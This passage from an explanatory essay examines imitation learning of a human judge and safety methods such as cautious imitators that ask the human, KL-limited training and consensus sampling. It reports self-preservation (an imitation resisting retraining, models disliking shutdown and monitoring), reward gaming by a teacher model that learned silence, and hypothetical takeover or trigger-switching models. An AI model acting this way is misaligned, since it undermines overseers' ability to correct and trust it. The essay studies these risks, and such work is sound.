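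However, reinforcement learning would undermine the reason for trusting the imitation. If the laboratory rewarded it for closing cases quickly, it would learn to do whatever closes cases quickly, even where the judge would act differently. It would be safer to keep imitation as the only goal and train a system on many people's long records, so that it learns how people change over the years. That would require data on lasting change, which hardly anyone has collected.

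Whatever the method, someone has to decide which changes to keep. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, treats this as a choice of which values to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in certain contexts. If the imitation grew more merciful after reading a thousand sad letters, the laboratory would have to decide whether the judge would have done the same. If the laboratory instead retrained all the copies on everything they wrote, a change in one copy's values could end up in every copy's weights.

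## Inputs that no human has faced

Everything discussed so far also happens to people, who meet recruiters, lose relatives and spend decades at work. But somebody will eventually write to the judge's imitation and truthfully tell it that it is a computer program trained on a judge, and no person has ever truthfully been told that.

The imitation might also work this out for itself. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a reply that came the next day would seem to take nearly three years. Nobody in a record of human behavior has been in the imitation's position. One commenter on the 2019 proposal *Just Imitate Humans?* pointed out that it has to make plans as something that never gets a hug, can copy itself, and can think faster when it gets more computing power.

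### Invented memories

Michael Cohen proposed recording households of people doing tasks at a computer and training a system to take each action with roughly the same probability as they would. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether such a system would think it was human and whether it would have childhood memories. Cohen replied that a good enough imitation would have false childhood memories. As long as its inputs looked like the ones the real people had received, anything conscious inside it would believe it was a real person. If an odd input would make the real people suspect they were inside a computer, the imitation would suspect it too.

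Dai then asked what would happen if the recorded people had never talked about their childhoods. The imitation would presumably invent some memories, and it might later realize that it had done so. Dai asked whether it could then panic or go crazy, either because a human might do so in that position or because the training had never covered it. Imitations that managed other imitations would have a further clue, and would probably guess that they were imitations themselves.

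Cohen thought these were worth considering but minor compared with the usual dangers of AI. He thought the question to ask was what the real demonstrators would do if called in to choose the next action. If they were well-adjusted, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange their situation became.

Language models already invent memories. In an experiment in *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), users described something they had lived through and invited a model to do the same. The model made up a past in about 40 percent of its turns. It still did so in 22 percent when its instructions described an ordinary assistant, so role-play explains only part of the effect. Telling the model that it had no past cut the rate from 39 to 1 percent, while an unrelated rule had no such effect.

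The judge's laboratory couldn't use that instruction, because the judge does have a past. Most of it lies outside the ten recorded years, so her imitation would have to invent most of her childhood and stay consistent with what it had invented for as long as it ran.

### A faithful breakdown and a wrong guess

Dai's two reasons for panic involve different failures. Suppose the judge would have a 3 percent chance of breaking down within a month if she became convinced she was a program. An imitation that also breaks down 3 percent of the time has copied her faithfully. More accurate training won't make it steadier, so the court would have to choose a tougher demonstrator or keep such letters away from it. An imitation that breaks down 40 percent of the time has predicted her reaction wrongly, and so has one that never breaks down, though the second error would be welcome.

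A breakdown could start a conversion. James thought a shock can bring down an arrangement of ideas that has already weakened. An imitation that stopped believing in its own past might look for something else to believe in.

The nearest real case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*. In 2025 a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions called it a digital agent. On March 31 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the firm that restocked the shop. It then claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

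This ended when it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as a joke. It gave this explanation to the baffled staff and went back to running the shop.

The episode resembles Dai's scenario, but it wasn't a conversion, because the change didn't last. It is also a single case, the model wasn't imitating anyone in particular, and Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how it ended. Even which failure it would illustrate is unclear. The emails could be an accurate imitation of human alarm, since a man whose colleagues told him that he had no body might well call security, but few people would recover by inventing a meeting.

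### Two models of the same judge

Wrong guesses about new situations are harder to correct than other errors, because more of the same data doesn't help. Suppose the learner is considering two models of the judge. In model A, she is steady by temperament and would stay steady whatever she learned about herself. In model B, she is steady because she is sure who she is, and she would fall apart if she stopped believing it. She believed it on every one of the recorded days, so both models give the same probability to everything she did. By Bayes' rule,

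odds of A over B after the record = odds before × (probability of the record under A) / (probability of the record under B)

The last fraction is exactly 1 however long the record is, so the learner's odds don't change. Suppose A gives a 1 percent chance of a breakdown after the letter, B gives 50 percent, and the starting odds were even. A learner that averages the two models would predict 25.5 percent, while one that keeps a single model would predict 1 percent or 50 percent. The judge's recorded behavior gives no reason to prefer any of these predictions.

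A commenter on Cohen's proposal gave the example of recorded people who care about having real experiences but have no reason to show it during training. Their imitation then fills the universe with people in virtual-reality pods who don't know their lives are fake.

Cohen mentioned a mathematical result that seems to rule this out, but it may require more data than the laboratory has. It concerns a learner that gives the true model some probability at the start and always predicts with whichever model currently seems most probable. With enough data, its predictions come as close as you like to the truth, even for events far in the future. But if the letter arrives in year eleven, the theorem allows the learner to predict the judge correctly only from year twelve, after watching her react. The real judge can never receive the letter as a true statement, so the laboratory can never observe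 her reaction to it.

The choice between A and B therefore depends on which one the learner favored before it saw any data, usually the simpler model. Cohen and Hutter use this preference to answer the worry that an imitation might plan like a human on most subjects and like a ruthless optimizer on a few. They call such a model "curiously cumbersome", because it has to specify the exceptions. The same argument applies to an imitation that behaves like the judge until the letter comes and monstrously afterwards. But it doesn't help decide between A and B, because both are ordinary human characters and neither needs a special exception. A preference for simplicity should protect an imitation better against inhuman reactions than against human reactions that differ from the judge's.

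The commenter with the virtual-reality example was less confident even about inhuman reactions. The commenter argued that a learner needs little data to notice that people pursue goals but a lot to learn all of those goals, so it might fill the gaps with something alien. This objection seems stronger against an imitation trained on a small record than against one also trained on most of what people have published about what they care about.

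Current models disagree about questions of this kind. In *What am I if not an AI*, a Mistral model always said it was a house cat when it had to name something other than an AI. A Llama model named various wild animals. When the answer had to be an artificial being, Llama described itself as a cyborg and told a story about how it got its implants, while Mistral refused and called itself Maria. The answers are harmless, and nobody can mark them wrong. Learning from enormous amounts of human text did not lead the two models to the same answers.

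### Whether there is a right answer

It is also unclear whether anyone could mark the judge's imitation wrong. Cohen's test compares an imitation with what the real person would do. Suppose the laboratory gave the real judge a letter saying that she is an imitation, and she laughed and threw it away. An imitation that did the same would pass the test, even though it would be mistaken about what it is.

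The laboratory could instead ask what she would do if she were convinced, but only an elaborate deception or a delusion could convince her, and a deceived or deluded judge seems a poor guide for a program that has just learned the truth. The laboratory could also ask what she would do if the letter were true, but then she would be the imitation, and the laboratory would be checking the imitation's behavior against itself. In either case, she couldn't foresee her own reaction, just as people can't foresee how becoming a parent will change them.

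One of the 2019 commenters thought the argument about imitations was really about uploads, hypothetical copies of a person's brain running on a computer. An upload of the judge could truthfully be sent the letter, and its reaction would be a reasonable standard for the imitation. So the question may have an answer in principle. But nobody can make an upload, and a laboratory that could would have little use for the imitation.

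Without such a standard, it makes no sense to ask whether the imitation reproduces, suppresses or amplifies the judge's tendency to convert after such a letter, because she has no conversion rate to compare with the imitation's. Some of her values may not apply to the imitation's situation either. *The Artificial Self* argues that human concepts such as self and identity often don't fit AI systems and need careful translation. Suppose the laboratory tells one copy of the imitation that it will be shut down tonight, that 999 other copies will keep running, and that a new copy will get its notes tomorrow. The copy can't work out from the judge's feelings about her own death whether this is more like dying or going home from work.

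In practice, designers settle the question themselves. *AI YOU Town* (2026) instructs its simulated people to answer truthfully if anyone asks whether they are an AI. *IMPersona* (2025), in which testers chatted for three minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human, told its model that it was a human being and not an AI, and supplied it with memories. Neither instruction came from the record of the person being imitated. Telling a model that it is human also creates the situation that worried Dai, in which an imitation later finds out that its designers misled it.

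What designers tell a model about its nature can also affect its answers to other questions. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chua and others, who trained models on text containing claims to be conscious. Afterwards the models expressed sadness about being shut down, disliked having their reasoning monitored, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. The training text mentioned none of these preferences. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two openly available models.

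This looks a little like James's account of conversion, in which one idea becomes central to a person and their other ideas rearrange around it. However, the models stayed cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so the change was mostly in what they said they wanted. It also came from further training, so it doesn't show what would happen if a model merely read the claim in a letter.

Reading can also have some effect. Pressing a model about its own nature can move it away from its assistant character, and Lu and colleagues concluded that training ties the model only loosely to that character. A letter about what the imitation is might therefore shift its character even if the imitation believed none of the letter.

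### When human values stop working

Another of Dai's objections would apply even to a perfect imitation. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. A tiny change to a photograph, for instance, can make an image classifier misidentify it. Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. They took shape in a narrow range of circumstances and may make sense only there. If so, a perfect imitation in a bizarre situation would reproduce a person whose values no longer made sense.

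One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the same worry about power. The commenter argued that people are reasonably harmless when they have little power over others but can quickly turn against them in unusual conditions, so a group of imitations might become a clique hostile to real people. Dai shared the concern.

An obvious reply is that people can use reason to notice when their instincts don't fit a situation. This has let them live fairly sensibly in cities and submarines, despite having evolved in very different conditions. Dai answers that reasoning is itself vulnerable to arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Cults and Nazism may be cases where people have exploited this vulnerability in one another.

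Human recruiters do persuade some people to join, but nine in ten of the guests Barker studied did not. Human values therefore seem to hold up fairly well against the pressure other humans can apply. There is no such evidence about a persuader far more skilled than any recruiter, or about someone who has spent 1,000 subjective years answering mail.

The imitations' operators would also be in a new situation. Cohen suggested that they could control the imitations because they would decide everything the imitations saw and could easily reward or punish them. He called this a dictator's dream. Dai objected that such power might corrupt the operators' own values, and Cohen conceded that this was a good point. If that happened, the operators might be the first to convert.

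### What a convert would still not do

Cohen and Hutter argue from the premises that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept extinction. Their argument doesn't rule out conversion, because people do convert, and an imitation that occasionally converts copies humanity more accurately than one that never does.

If an imitation's conversions resemble human ones, it will almost always end up with values that many people already hold. Ratisbonne became a priest, and the spendthrift William James describes became a miser. Even people who join violent movements nearly always want some group of humans to win.

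Suppose, for illustration, that an imitation converts 20 times in 10,000 subjective years and that one conversion in a million leads to a creed that welcomes human extinction. The chance that it adopts such a creed in that time is then about 20 in a million. The imitation would still have to take over the world with the abilities of a judge. If a million independent copies ran for that long, about 20 would adopt the creed at some point, but the others would greatly outnumber them.

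The premise about control is weaker than it looks, though. No human has gained total control partly because no human has had the chance. Everyone so far has had one body, one lifetime and rivals of similar ability. An imitation could have thousands of copies and run 1,000 times faster than its rivals. Each message it sent might be one that the judge could have written, yet together the messages might achieve something no judge ever has. Cohen began the 2019 proposal by asking whether large numbers of fast imitations could gain enough control over the world to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. If someone used imitations in that way, the human record would be little guide to their behavior, and the argument would rest mainly on the premise, which still seems sound, that very few people would accept extinction.

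Imitations could also cause many problems short of extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people generally resist death and brainwashing even though they don't want to wipe out humanity. If the laboratory announced that it would retrain the imitation of the judge to be less merciful, a faithful copy would object and might look for ways to prevent the retraining, even if it had not converted.

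One of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer is especially close to the case of the letter. They trace it to the writer Gwern Branwen, who considered it plausible rather than likely. An imitation trained on text might treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue it the way such stories go. Cohen and Hutter reply that the training text came from people, so the imitation has no reason to prefer this explanation unless someone deliberately sets up the story. Even then, they argue, it would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world, even if their characters do it.

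The point about authors is convincing about extinction. The other reply is weaker once the letter has arrived, because the context then contains a true statement that the imitation is an AI, and much of what people have written about machines discovering what they are is fiction. The imitation might stop imitating the judge and start behaving like a robot from a film. It wouldn't take over the world, but the court could no longer use it.

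### Which strange inputs matter

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems will probably behave strangely on some new inputs, but he objects to treating this as enough to predict disaster. The strange behavior would also have to be catastrophic and occur on inputs the system meets in practice. Image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, yet they can work well enough on ordinary photographs they have never seen. Similarly, an imitation of a person might behave absurdly on some inputs without causing harm, if those inputs never come up in practice.

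The letter is different, because the judge's imitation would almost certainly receive it. People who suspect they are writing to a machine often say so. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems that seize power, but an imitation could serve a court badly without seizing power if it quietly concluded that nothing in its world was real and began to treat prison sentences as fiction. His argument therefore supports the claim that imitations won't cause extinction more than it supports trusting an imitation as one trusts the judge. He also warns that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case.

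The laboratory could test the letter on thousands of copies of the imitation before letting it answer real mail. It would then know how often the copies broke down or changed their values, but not whether the judge would have done the same.

History offers a partial substitute, since people have often faced things that nobody before them had faced. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text published before 1931. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was according to the model. The wording became more improbable for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the improbability leveled off.

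The model could handle some novelty. Given a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, it could sometimes write a correct one-line program. In one case, it turned the code for a simple cipher into the code for deciphering it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct programs were also either very simple or small changes to the examples.

These tests measured surprise and skill, not changes of values. To study conversion, researchers could train imitations on the letters and diaries of people writing in the 1920s, tell the imitations about the atomic bomb, and compare their reactions with what the same people wrote after 1945. This would test whether an imitation can predict how a particular person would respond to something completely new. The training text would have to exclude later events more thoroughly than talkie's, which contained some details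 of the Second World War and the United Nations.

Such a model might not notice its own situation. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that talkie isn't yet smart enough to work out its cutoff date by introspection. An equally limited imitation of the judge might answer letters for years without noticing that it never aged. A more capable one could probably work out its situation from the dates on the postmarks.

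## Asking the human when the imitation is unsure

The laboratory could ask the judge about most things that happen to her imitation, though nobody can truthfully tell her that she is a program. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, describes an imitation that asks the person when its models of that person make different predictions, and proves a limit on how likely the imitation is to do something the person would almost never do. This limit is the closest thing so far to a guarantee that an imitation won't amplify a tendency to convert.

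### The lowest credible probability

The imitation starts with a list of possible models of the judge. Each has a weight, the probability that it is the right one, and the imitation updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees her act. At each step it ranks the models by weight and treats a model as credible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The imitation then gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitation asks the judge to choose.

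Suppose a close friend of the judge has died, and the imitation can either carry on working or announce that it is leaving for a convent. Model A, which has a weight of 95 percent, assigns conversion a probability of 0.001. Model B, which has a weight of 5 percent, assigns it 0.2. An ordinary Bayesian imitation converts with the weighted average probability, 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.011. The cautious imitation takes each action with the lower of the two models' probabilities, so it converts with probability 0.001 and carries on working with probability 0.8. It asks the human with the remaining probability, 0.199.

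The judge might answer by converting, so the imitation's total rate depends on which model is right.

| Probability of conversion | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Averaging imitation | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Cautious imitation, acting alone | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Cautious imitation, counting her answers | 0.0012 | 0.041 |

The caution protects against converting far too often, but not against converting far too rarely. If A is right, the imitation converts slightly more often than she would. If B is right, it converts about a fifth as often as she would. Cohen and colleagues say that, under their results, some events may happen only with the demonstrator, but none can happen only with the imitator. So when its models disagree, this imitation avoids amplifying her tendency to convert, but does so by suppressing it.

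The imitation also learns from her answers. Each time she carries on after such a death, the odds of A over B rise by about 25 percent. The odds start at 19 to 1, and if α is 0.001, B remains credible until they pass 999 to 1, which takes 18 answers. She could give 18 answers about wording in an afternoon. But the imitation asks only one time in five, so it would need about 90 deaths to get 18 answers about bereavement. B will therefore remain credible for the rest of her life, unless the two models also disagree about something more ordinary.

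### What the theorems promise

The guarantees hold only while the true model of the judge is among those the imitation keeps. If that model's starting weight is *w*, the probability that it is ever dropped is at most α/*w*, so α has to be much smaller than *w*. Koen Holtman gave an example of α being too large in a comment on Cohen's forum post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). If ten billion models start with equal weight and α is 0.0001, the imitation keeps only ten thousand of them, almost certainly not including the true one.

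While the true model is credible, the imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the judge would. If we also count the times the imitation asks and she chooses the action, the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if she always chose, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. These factors multiply over a run. If the imitation asks with probability 0.01 at each of 100 letters, any particular sequence of events is at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would have been with her in charge.

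The theorem on unlikely events covers cases where nobody knows in advance how often the imitation will ask. Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps if the judge acts throughout. Let *q* be the probability that it happens when the imitation runs and the true model stays credible. Then

*q* ≤ *m* / (log(*m*/27*p*) − 3 log log(1 + (*m*/*p*)^(1/3)/3))³

where *m* = *t*²*s* and *s* = *N*(24/*w* + 12)/α³, with *N* the number of possible actions. The theorem assumes that the list of models includes the true one. It also assumes that neither the judge nor the world reacts differently depending on whether she or the imitation chose an action. As *p* approaches zero, so does the bound, though very slowly.

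The bound is useless for conversion. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, *s* is about 500 billion. The proof implies that the bound can drop below 1 only if *p* is less than exp(−*m*^(1/3)), which even for a single decision is smaller than one in 10^3,400. The judge's chance of converting is far larger than that. The theorem also leaves out the 1 percent chance that the true model drops out, which is ten times a conversion rate of 0.001. Lowering α would reduce that chance but make *s* even larger.

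The method may work much better than the theorem guarantees. Cohen said on the forum that it could probably keep the chance of a catastrophe close to the demonstrator's own, but hadn't proved this, and was 75 percent confident that the weakness lay in the proof rather than in the method. The bound is so loose partly because it allows for bad events that happen mainly in runs with far more questions than usual.

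### How often it asks

A second theorem shows that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an endless run, the expected total is at most *s*. The imitation's questions must therefore become rare, though they may never stop.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on their travel agent with fussy clients. The imitation had 531,441 models to choose from and an α of 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the human about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at three steps in eight, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem would have allowed the imitation to ask at every step for the first 10^50 steps.

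But the test included nothing as rare as a conversion. Each client wanted each feature of a restaurant a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, and the imitation had thousands of chances to learn which. The agent also never changed how it chose.

Rare triggers could require many more questions. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a hard case in which each wrong model agrees with the person except at one moment, which differs from model to model. The imitation then has to ask at each of these moments, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*w*. Cohen agreed that the number could be no better than this and that the proven bound was worse, but he found the case preposterous in practice because most wrong models would make many mistakes early on. Christiano wasn't reassured, because if describing the right model takes 100 bits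 more than describing a harmful one, there could be about 2^100 harmful models with more weight than the right one.

They were discussing models that wait for a good moment to do harm, but the same difficulty arises with harmless models of the judge. One might predict that she converts after a bereavement, another after a scandal at the court, and a third after a long illness. All three fit ten uneventful years equally well, so an imitation that gave weight to all of them would have to ask about each trigger separately.

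Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while before the imitation starts, so that the true model begins with more weight. Ten years of the judge's letters, recorded beforehand, would rule out nearly every model that got her prose style or her sentencing wrong, but they wouldn't distinguish between models whose predictions differ only for events she never lived through.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, sketched a method that needs fewer questions. It assumes that the harmful models have a combined weight of at most ε and the true model a weight of at least δ. The imitation asks only when the harmful models could change its decision, so the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Kosoy worked this out for people who always act the same way in the same situation. Christiano expected the ratio ε/δ to be squared for people who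 act partly at random, such as someone with a small chance of converting. If the harmful models had 1,000 times the weight of the true one, squaring the ratio would raise the number of questions from about a thousand to about a million.

### When something optimizes against the imitation

An averaging imitation that converts with probability 0.011 can be risky when the laboratory selects from many drafts. Suppose the laboratory has it write 100 draft replies after the friend's death and sends the one that a scoring program rates highest, and the program happens to give devout letters high scores. The chance that at least one draft announces a conversion is 67 percent. It would be about 10 percent if each draft had the judge's own probability of 0.001.

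Reinforcement learning can search much more thoroughly than this. Developers usually try to keep a rewarded model close to an imitation of people by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. For a single choice, this is the sum of π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/β(*a*)) over all actions, where π is the rewarded model and β the imitation. If the imitation gives an action probability *p*, making that action certain produces a divergence of −log *p*. Making conversion certain would therefore produce a divergence of 4.5 nats from the averaging imitation and 6.9 from the judge herself. With a limit of 5 nats, training could make the averaging imitation convert every time, but not if the laboratory measured divergence from the judge.

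The gap can be much larger. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that an ideal Bayesian imitation can give some probability to behavior that the demonstrator would never show. The proof pairs each model of the judge with a twin that acts identically until some simple event first happens, then pursues reward by any means. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Because the event has never happened, no amount of recorded behavior can lower that fraction. A system trained with rewards can then wait for the event and switch to the twin's behavior for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats.

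More data hardly helps, because there will always be simple events that have never happened before. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The first letter telling the imitation that it is a program would be one of these simple, new events.

The proof is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that a learner should give models like these twins very little weight. A weight of one in a million hardly matters if the imitation just samples its actions, but it can matter a great deal if training searches for whatever earns the most reward.

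Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. A rewarded copy played a teacher, the original played the student, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The total budget for a conversation was 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, training can make a behavior certain only if the original shows it in at least one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 human conversations was silent like this. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the rewarded one in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20.

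Most of the divergence from the original model came at the start. After a few empty replies, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A conversion would probably be similar, since an imitation with several devout letters in its context already predicts that the next one will be devout. A limit on the average divergence per word would hardly restrain it, because years of low-divergence sentences can follow a single high-divergence one.

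The paper's remedy is to measure distance from the cautious imitation instead. As long as the true model is credible, the cautious imitation never gives an action more probability than the judge does, so any system within 10 nats of the imitation is also within 10 nats of her. If she would never do something, a system with a finite budget can't do it either. The rewarded system has to be able to stop and ask, because its budget may not allow any useful action.

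But nobody knows how to build a practical version. A laboratory could train several models and treat those as the credible ones, which the researchers call a possible step in the right direction. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The risk would be more reasonable for an imitation that drafts letters under supervision.

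*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related rule that runs on existing models. The rule draws an answer from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if even the models that give it the lowest probability still give it a fair one. After *R* failed attempts, it declines to answer. If the user assumes that *s* of the models are safe, the risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. With models A and B, *s* = 1 and one attempt, this is the cautious rule, except that it declines instead of asking. A second attempt lowers the chance of declining from 0.199 to 0.04 and raises the chance of conversion only to 0.0012. However, if B is right, the rule suppresses the judge's tendency even more than asking her would.

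In one test, a third of the image sources hid a secret number in their pictures. Picking a source at random produced such a picture a third of the time, while the consensus rule never did in 30 trials. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially in long texts. The same problem would affect an imitation of the judge that chose one word at a time. If disagreement among its credible models gave it a 1 percent chance of asking the human at each word, it would ask at least once in 99 percent of 500-word letters.

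### What asking does to the person

Asking works as a safeguard only if the judge can answer safely, and she may not be able to when reading the question could convert her. If a recruiter has sent the imitation a thousand letters, its models' predictions will differ most on the letters most likely to convert her, so those are the ones she would have to read. In the sketch, Kosoy assumed that replacing a safe action with a question can't make it unsafe, and added that this assumption "can and should be questioned".

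The theorems assume that she answers as she would after everything in the imitation's history. If the imitation has corresponded with the recruiter for three subjective years, reading the whole correspondence may convert her. She could avoid that danger by reading only a half-page summary, but then she would not be answering as someone who had been through those three years.

The theorems would still hold if the judge converted, because they compare the imitation with her, whatever happens to her. Holtman gave an example in which an imitation kills its demonstrator. Every later question goes unanswered, so the imitation learns to do nothing, and this counts as matching the demonstrator perfectly. Similarly, an imitation whose questions converted the judge would go on to copy her as a convert. The laboratory could ask several people who knew her instead of relying on her alone, though their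 answers would only be guesses about what she would do.

Speed is another obstacle. At 5,000 letters per subjective year and 1,000 times human speed, the imitation would answer 5 million letters per calendar year. If it asked about 4 percent of them, as the travel agent's imitation did with its recommendations, the judge would get about 200,000 questions a year. At ten minutes each, they would take her about 90 hours a day. Even if she worked eight hours every day of the year, she could keep up only if it asked about fewer than one letter in 285. Each answer would also keep the imitation waiting for about a week of its own time. Running many copies wouldn't help, since a single event could make all of them stop and ask at once.

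### Knowing when to ask

Later work reduces some of these problems. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study a learner that can make irreversible mistakes and asks a mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that the rate of questions and the average shortfall from the mentor's performance both approach zero over time. The proof assumes that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones. That seems doubtful for conversion, where two nearly identical letters might affect a person very differently. Both quantities can also fall very slowly if situations differ in many ways. With ten dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall grows as the number of steps to the power 21/22, which is almost as fast as the number of steps.

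Cohen and colleagues assume that the true person is on the list, but they admit this is often unrealistic because a computer model of a person will always be slightly wrong. All the models might be wrong about conversion in the same way. If the judge's real chance of converting after a death were 0.0001 and every credible model estimated it at 0.001, the imitation would convert ten times as often as she would and never ask, because its models would all give the same estimate.

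*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Its learner compares its chosen policy with a small set of rivals that also fit the record, and stops once the rivals have disagreed with that policy too much. It can handle people who act partly at random, and its guarantees weaken gradually if none of the policies is exactly right. It needs recordings of what the person encountered in the new circumstances, but not of what she did there. The laboratory could collect such recordings if it moved the judge to another court, but it couldn't collect them for a run of 1,000 subjective years.

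The guarantee also limits average loss rather than the probability of rare events. A system could convert ten times as often as a person whose rate is 0.1 percent and still meet a tolerance of 1 percent. For people who act partly at random, Goel and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance. Tightening the tolerance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would multiply that minimum by 1,000.
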